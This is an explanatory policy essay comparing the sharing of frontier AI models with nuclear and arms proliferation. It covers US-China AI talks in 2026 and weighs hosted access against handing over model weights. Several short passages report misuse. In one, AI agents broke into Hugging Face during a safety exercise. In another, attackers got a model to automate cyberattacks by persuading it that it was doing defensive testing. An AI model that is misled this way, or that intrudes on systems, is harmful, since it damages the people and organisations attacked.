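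The later record gives the argument fair support. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop work that could have led to a bomb. The Soviet Union supplied reactor fuel to its East European allies and took back the spent fuel, from which they might otherwise have extracted plutonium. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and Western pressure led South Africa to abandon the site.

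South Africa built bombs anyway, because neither superpower had enough influence over it. China and France supplied other countries from outside the treaty, and the United States relaxed its pressure on Pakistan during the Afghan war. West Germany, the country Moscow worried about most, had already promised in 1954 not to make the bomb at home, so the treaty may have done less to stop it than it seems.

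### What Bessent announced in May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 14 May Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol of good practice in AI so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese analysis from Fudan University, concluded that Bessent wanted to counter non-state actors rather than restrain states. In its view, this moved the talks away from military rivalry and towards a threat both governments could accept as shared.

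Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that officials feared criminals or terrorists could use Mythos to disrupt the financial system. But in the same interview, Bessent claimed that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the models and "roll those out to the world". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that day that China would not accept a place in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

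Neither government put the protocol in writing. The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". AI Safety in China's newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. China had therefore confirmed the talks but not the purpose Bessent described.

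### What the two governments wrote in September

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) shows that the two governments were still settling dates in late July. Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and this time both sides published something about AI.

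The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". According to the White House, they had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence".

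China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) kept the term "AI" and reported Xi as saying that the two sides could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He added that people must keep AI under their control and that the two countries should not "guard against each other". The Chinese passage on AI does not mention the incident channel, and the American wording on the dialogue does not mention preventing misuse.

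"Misuse" could cover terrorism, but equally fraud, deepfakes or an American cyberattack. The same American fact sheet recorded the two presidents' agreement that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", but neither government named anyone who should not have advanced AI.

The governments also did not explain what the incident channel was for. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. This had already happened in July, when nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

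Triolo pointed out that both countries would have to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on when to tell the other government. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought these incidents could include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. Even under that definition, the channel would help the two governments talk after an armed group had used a model in an attack, but it would not forbid anyone to supply the model.

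### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the United States had not yet published its own account.

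The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also described the agreement as a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a human involved. Only the first description would cover a drone that picks its own target in a small strike. VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

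The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

| Meeting | What American officials said or wrote | What the Chinese government wrote |
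|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Spoken: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors. Written: nothing on AI | An agreement to start a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | Written: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Continued dialogue, joint prevention of "misuse and abuse", human control |
| Shenzhen, November | Spoken: human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Cooperation against safety risks, and human control |

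None of these written passages on AI includes the aim that Bessent announced in May or mentions partners, allies or proxies. A Chinese commerce ministry statement in October did mention non-state actors, and it also promised easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Bessent may have been describing what Washington wanted rather than what China had accepted. Washington's priorities also seem to have changed over the summer, since Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in the meetings just before the September summit. China probably did not object to the aim. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had written in May that the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors was among the most pressing risks of AI, and her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two governments to discuss terrorist misuse.

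### Whether a narrow promise is worth having

Keeping the most dangerous models from terrorists looks like the easiest promise for Washington and Beijing to make. Both would be targets for terrorists, and neither would have to slow its own development or trust the other with its military plans. Triolo has suggested that the two governments "define red lines" that include the use of AI by non-state actors. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that he wanted the two leading countries to talk about parameters "just so there is some kind of international agreement".

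Even some supporters of the talks think red lines are too ambitious for now. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular exchanges between technical experts on a short list of risks, including cyberattacks and help with making weapons. They reject negotiating reciprocal concessions and argue that, without a minimum of trust, the two governments are not ready to limit model releases.

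In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In their commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander approve of this as a model because each government had its own reasons for the policy and neither made it depend on the other's promise. The two governments could make a similar declaration about terrorists. It would not bind them, but it would be more than they have now.

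Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, has argued that the talks should aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's too. A promise about terrorists would constrain neither. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that this treats the talks as arms control, which neither government has agreed to. According to VOA, McGuire himself judged after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

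Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and thought talks would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property. That danger is real if the two sides compare how they test their models, but they could promise to deny models to others while sharing few secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other in 1967 either, but they had inspections to help them. Nobody has yet proposed a way to check who has received a copy of an AI model.

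Open-weight models are a harder problem for the promise. If China published a model as capable as Mythos, terrorists could download it, so a serious promise would have to limit what companies publish. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks to press China on this, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back its industry. They add that the United States encourages its own developers to publish models. The two governments could limit the promise to models that developers choose not to publish, but it would soon protect very little if other companies release similar models within a year, as Anthropic expects.

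Another objection is that the proposal does not cover partners. Washington and Beijing could each keep the promise while giving a dangerous model to a friendly government, and if they limited it to "terrorists", they could arm proxies as well. A supporter could answer that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was worth having even though it too left out what the superpowers wanted to keep doing. That is only partly persuasive, because the treaty did forbid both of them to help their allies get the bomb. The superpowers agreed on that rule for states 36 years before Resolution 1540 extended the ban to non-state actors. Bessent's proposal began with non-state actors and did not restrict the governments themselves.

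## How sharing AI compares with sharing the bomb

Bessent's proposal would leave Washington and Beijing free to share dangerous AI with partners they choose. Past suppliers of nuclear and conventional weapons had much the same freedom, with very different results. The last two rows of the table cover what has happened with AI so far.

| Supplier and recipient | Supplier's motive | What changed hands | Could the supplier take it back? | Secrecy | Payment | Outcome for the supplier | Retransfer |
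|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, from 1958 | Alliance against the Soviet Union | Warhead designs, uranium, missiles | Not the designs or uranium, but it can stop servicing the missiles | Public agreement, secret details | Plutonium, and money for missiles | A lasting ally that depends on it | Banned without consent, none known |
| Soviet Union and China, 1954–60 | Probably Mao's political support | Enrichment plant, missiles, training | Only its experts and later deliveries | Military help secret | China paid some costs and sold uranium | A hostile nuclear neighbour | China later used some of its knowledge to help Pakistan |
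| United States and France, from 1970 | Better relations | Advice on missiles, perhaps on warheads | No, but it could withhold further advice | Secret until 1989 | None required | Better relations for a time, little leverage | None known |
| China and Pakistan, from 1976 | A counterweight to India | A bomb design and, by Khan's account, uranium for two bombs | No | Secret and denied | Centrifuge technology | A lasting partner, some American trade restrictions | The design reached Libya |
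| United States and Afghan fighters, from 1986 | Soviet losses | Stinger missiles | Only by buying them | Mostly given up | None | Soviet withdrawal, though the missiles' part in it is disputed | Some reached the Taliban |
| Iran and the Houthis | Pressure on common enemies | Missiles, drones, technical knowledge | No | Denied | Not known | A partner that can attack ships and Saudi Arabia | Weapons and training for Al-Shabaab |
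| American companies and foreign users, 2026 | Sales, and repair of software flaws | Hosted access to frontier models | Yes, within hours | Public, but many partners unnamed | Fable 5 is on sale | Allies looked for alternatives after the June cut-off | Unauthorised users reached Mythos |
| Chinese companies and anyone, since 2025 | Users and recognition | Model weights | No | None | Free | Users worldwide | Anyone can copy them |

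The United States did best with Britain, which still needs American servicing for its missiles. Britain also holds American warhead designs and uranium that Washington could not recover, but it is not known to have passed them on. That restraint is probably due as much to the two countries' interests staying close since 1958 as to the servicing. When interests diverged, as Moscow's and Beijing's did, the supplier had little left to bargain with.

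### What the supplier keeps

Britain's Trident missiles, which the United States services, are the obvious nuclear parallel to hosted access. Britain pays for the arrangement, and in the 1980s a minister told Parliament that its share included part of the capital cost of the jointly used facilities at Kings Bay (Hansard, *King's Bay missile processing agreement*).

But this comparison understates the control that hosted access gives the supplier. Without American servicing, the British nuclear force would decay over years, whereas Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the day it received the June letter. Hosted access is closer to the American warheads that British forces in Germany trained to use, which were to stay in American custody until the United States released them. A developer can also monitor how customers use a hosted model and weaken the model without telling them. CFR's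 *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* warns that allies won't adopt models that a developer can secretly weaken.

Using this control also harms the supplier. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron told a G7 lunch in June that a country able to "turn off the switch" would damage its own AI companies as well as its customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the cut-off to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A frontier model would be harder to duplicate, but allies have the same reason to try.

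Weights are at the other extreme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes published weights as "irreversibly proliferated". Giving a private copy to one government is only slightly safer, because the supplier chooses the first recipient but cannot control later ones. China could have asked Pakistan to return the uranium ingots it supplied, and Khan says he offered to return them, but a government that returned a disk of weights could keep a copy. Weights therefore carry the risks of both Chinese gifts, since the recipient can use them at once, like the uranium, and copy them for others, like the bomb design that reached Libya, though it still needs chips to run them.

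The Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights made a similar distinction, controlling copies only while control could still make a difference. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and officials were to presume refusal except for a list of close allies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), it exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one.

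Chips leave the supplier with less control than hosted access but more than weights. They resemble the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which China could finish and run after Moscow recalled its engineers. But chips go out of date within a few years, so a recipient that wants to keep up has to return to the supplier. The American rule of November 2026 is also meant to keep some legal control over chips after delivery, by requiring foreign data centres to get a licence if they later take on large Chinese customers. That works only if the owner obeys or Washington finds out about the violation. Hendrycks and his co-authors want firmer control, with advanced chips treated like enriched uranium, a licence required for each transfer, and technology in the chips that reveals their location.

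### Applying the conditions for selective help

A supplier of AI can easily find an enemy it shares with its partner. India is still a rival of both China and Pakistan, and Chinese state hackers attack American allies as well as the United States. But Pakistan's bomb restrained India without being used, while a hacking tool hurts an enemy only when somebody uses it. A supplier that wants to weaken the common enemy therefore needs a partner willing to attack, which makes the transfer riskier. A supplier of defensive tools doesn't need a shared enemy state, since criminals threaten almost everyone.

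Kroenig argued that strong states fear the spread of the bomb because it protects weaker states from invasion. An AI model that finds software flaws gives no such protection, so a strong supplier loses less by sharing it. The danger is that a partner could turn hostile and use the model against the supplier's own banks and ministries.

How much damage a former partner could do depends on how well the supplier defends itself. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt. The models were fairly easy to detect, and the real campaigns seen so far exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Mythos has since gone further in tests. A former partner with such a model could do expensive damage, but it would not threaten the supplier's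 survival, as a nuclear-armed partner might.

Nobody can press the United States or China to stop sharing AI the way Washington once pressed Argentina over its planned sale to Libya. Allies can buy elsewhere, and Washington can restrict China's access to chips, but China reportedly kept supporting Chang Guang Satellite after private American complaints. Smaller suppliers are easier to pressure. The United Arab Emirates develops its own open-weight Falcon models, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for an AI partnership. Kroenig would expect such caution from a state that depends on a superpower.

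AI most clearly meets the condition of competition. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, according to the National Law Review. A government that Washington refuses can download a Chinese model the same day. In Gheorghe's terms, the buyer has a second supplier, and a cartel of great powers would need both Washington and Beijing. Competition also pushes suppliers to loosen their terms, since a customer worried about being cut off will value a copy of the model's weights more than an account with the supplier.

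Whether a recipient is already close to having the capability depends on what counts as close. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, and Woodward and Rogoyski think no other country is credibly on course to build frontier models independently. But they also say "a determined state can always build last year's model", because the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If being able to run a good older model counted as the "substantial progress" that Congress required in 1958, almost every government would qualify. Refusing to help a partner would then delay it by a few months, and helping would bring influence for only about as long.

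### A client state with links to an armed group

Suppose a supplier's best model is eight months ahead of anything the public can download, and a client state wants it for its security services, which also support an armed group. The supplier can offer hosted access or a copy of the weights. The eight-month gap is based on a May estimate by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The other numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

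1. After eight months the group could download a model just as good, so the calculation covers only that period.
2. The client's use of the model is worth 10 points a month to the supplier under hosted access. It is worth 12 with weights, because the client can run them on secret networks without fearing a cut-off.
3. In each month there is a 5 per cent chance that someone in the security services passes the model, or an account, to the group.
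4. The supplier notices misuse of a hosted account after a month and closes it. It cannot recall weights, so the group keeps those.
5. Each month of use by the group costs the supplier 40 points, through attacks on its own companies and blame for attacks on others.

| | Hosted access | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit over eight months | 80 | 96 |
| Expected months of use by the group | 0.4 | 1.6 |
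| Expected cost | 16 | 64 |
| Net benefit | 64 | 32 |

The group's expected use of a hosted account is eight months times 5 per cent. For weights, it is the sum of each month's chance that they have already leaked, which rises from 5 per cent in the first month to about 34 per cent in the eighth.

On these numbers the supplier should offer hosted access, but different assumptions can reverse that. If the supplier never noticed the misuse, hosted access would expose it as much as sharing weights would, and the net benefit of hosted access would fall to 16, below the 32 for weights. Monitoring can miss a lot. In 2025, Chinese operators automated their attacks with Anthropic's model, using commercial accounts and persuading the model that it was doing defensive testing.

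If the supplier's lead over public models were four months instead of eight, the net benefits would be nearly equal, at about 32 for hosted access and 29 for weights. As open models catch up, a supplier loses less by giving weights away.

The choice depends most on how the supplier views the armed group. If the group mainly attacks the supplier's enemies, the supplier may count the group's use of the model as a small cost. If that cost is below about 13 points a month, transferring the weights becomes the better choice, even though the supplier cannot undo it. The supplier might also want to deny its part, which would be easier if it transferred the weights. Hosted access leaves records on the supplier's servers or on those of a company it can question, while a group that runs its own copy leaves none there.

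### Where the comparison is weak

The nuclear suppliers were governments, even when state companies made the deliveries. The leading AI models belong to companies, which choose many of their customers and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. Theories about why states help each other therefore explain only part of how AI is shared. The companies could also stop supplying for reasons unrelated to security. Woodward and Rogoyski consider them financially fragile because they borrow and invest far more than they earn.

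Weights are also much easier to copy than anything in a nuclear programme except a document. In the 1990s Washington tried to control something similarly easy to copy when it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, industry objected, and the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000. Frontier models are harder to reproduce than encryption because training them costs so much, but once somebody publishes or steals the weights, they can be copied as easily as encryption software.

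Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the task. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The gap in cyberattacks seems larger. The same month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. A government could therefore withhold a real advantage in cyberattacks for some months, even while open models match its companies' models at most other work.

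Mythos and its rivals can also protect the people who receive them by finding flaws before attackers exploit them. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for software flaws, found a serious one in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about it, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Refusing an ally such a tool leaves it more exposed to attackers, who may get similar AI through a hijacked account or an open model. Britain and France wanted American nuclear help to deter an attack, but warhead designs could not have fixed weaknesses in their defences. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may also draw money and attention away from better cyber defences.

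Lieber and Press's argument depends on investigators tracing an attack. If an attacker ran an AI model on its own computers, investigators may not learn which model it used. Cyberattacks are also usually less destructive than a nuclear explosion, so the threat of retaliation should restrain a supplier of AI less than a supplier of nuclear weapons.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

*Superintelligence Strategy* takes the nuclear comparison further than most. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors" by controlling chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. They predict that rival powers would sabotage any project that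 seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Critics have mostly attacked the sabotage proposal. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that it would work as nuclear deterrence does, partly because a state might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the parallel was meant as a teaching aid. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas their scheme threatens to disrupt a project beforehand, so it doesn't depend on identifying an attacker. That answers the objection about attribution, but sabotage has little to do with sharing, because it can stop a data centre from training a new model but can't stop a partner from using a copy it already has.

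In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to treating AI as a proliferation problem. They argue that AI is useful across the whole economy, that it has no ingredient as easy to withhold as uranium or plutonium, and that its military value rises gradually. An old AI model does not change a state's position in the world as a single old bomb does. They cite the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as evidence that even the best chokepoint can be evaded. They prefer safety standards like those for aviation and medicines.

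They are right that AI capability comes in degrees, which makes selective sharing easier. A supplier of nuclear weapons could give a design or withhold it. An AI supplier can offer an ally its best model, sell others a version with weaker cyber abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and make everyone else wait. Their point about ingredients counts more against permanent denial than against controls that buy time. They accept that export controls delay a country's rivals, and that delay may be enough for a supplier that wants to give its friends a lead of several months.

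The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, says Washington and Beijing both make a "category error" by treating AI as a class of weapons (NIPP 2026). An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that non-proliferation is easier for nuclear technology because its civilian and military uses are sharply separate, while those of AI are not. The article overstates how separate the nuclear uses are, since China's bomb programme began with Soviet help for peaceful research and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allows states to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. The line is still clearer than for AI, where the same search for software flaws serves both attackers and defenders.

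Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and defends the comparison against the charge that the technologies are too different. She argues that even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI offers a useful lesson. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some of the works she reviews warn that rivals would take the same view of a scheme that locked in one country's lead in AI. She also describes a proposal for an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of states, set rules on its use, and give others a share of the benefits.

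That proposal would make selective sharing an open policy, whereas the suppliers of the 1970s had to keep theirs secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests another model, the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that produced the F-35 aircraft, in which Washington has first access to the advanced capabilities and allies get limited access. This model is closer to Project Glasswing than the bomb is, but allies who buy the F-35 receive the aircraft, while Anthropic's foreign partners have received only user accounts.
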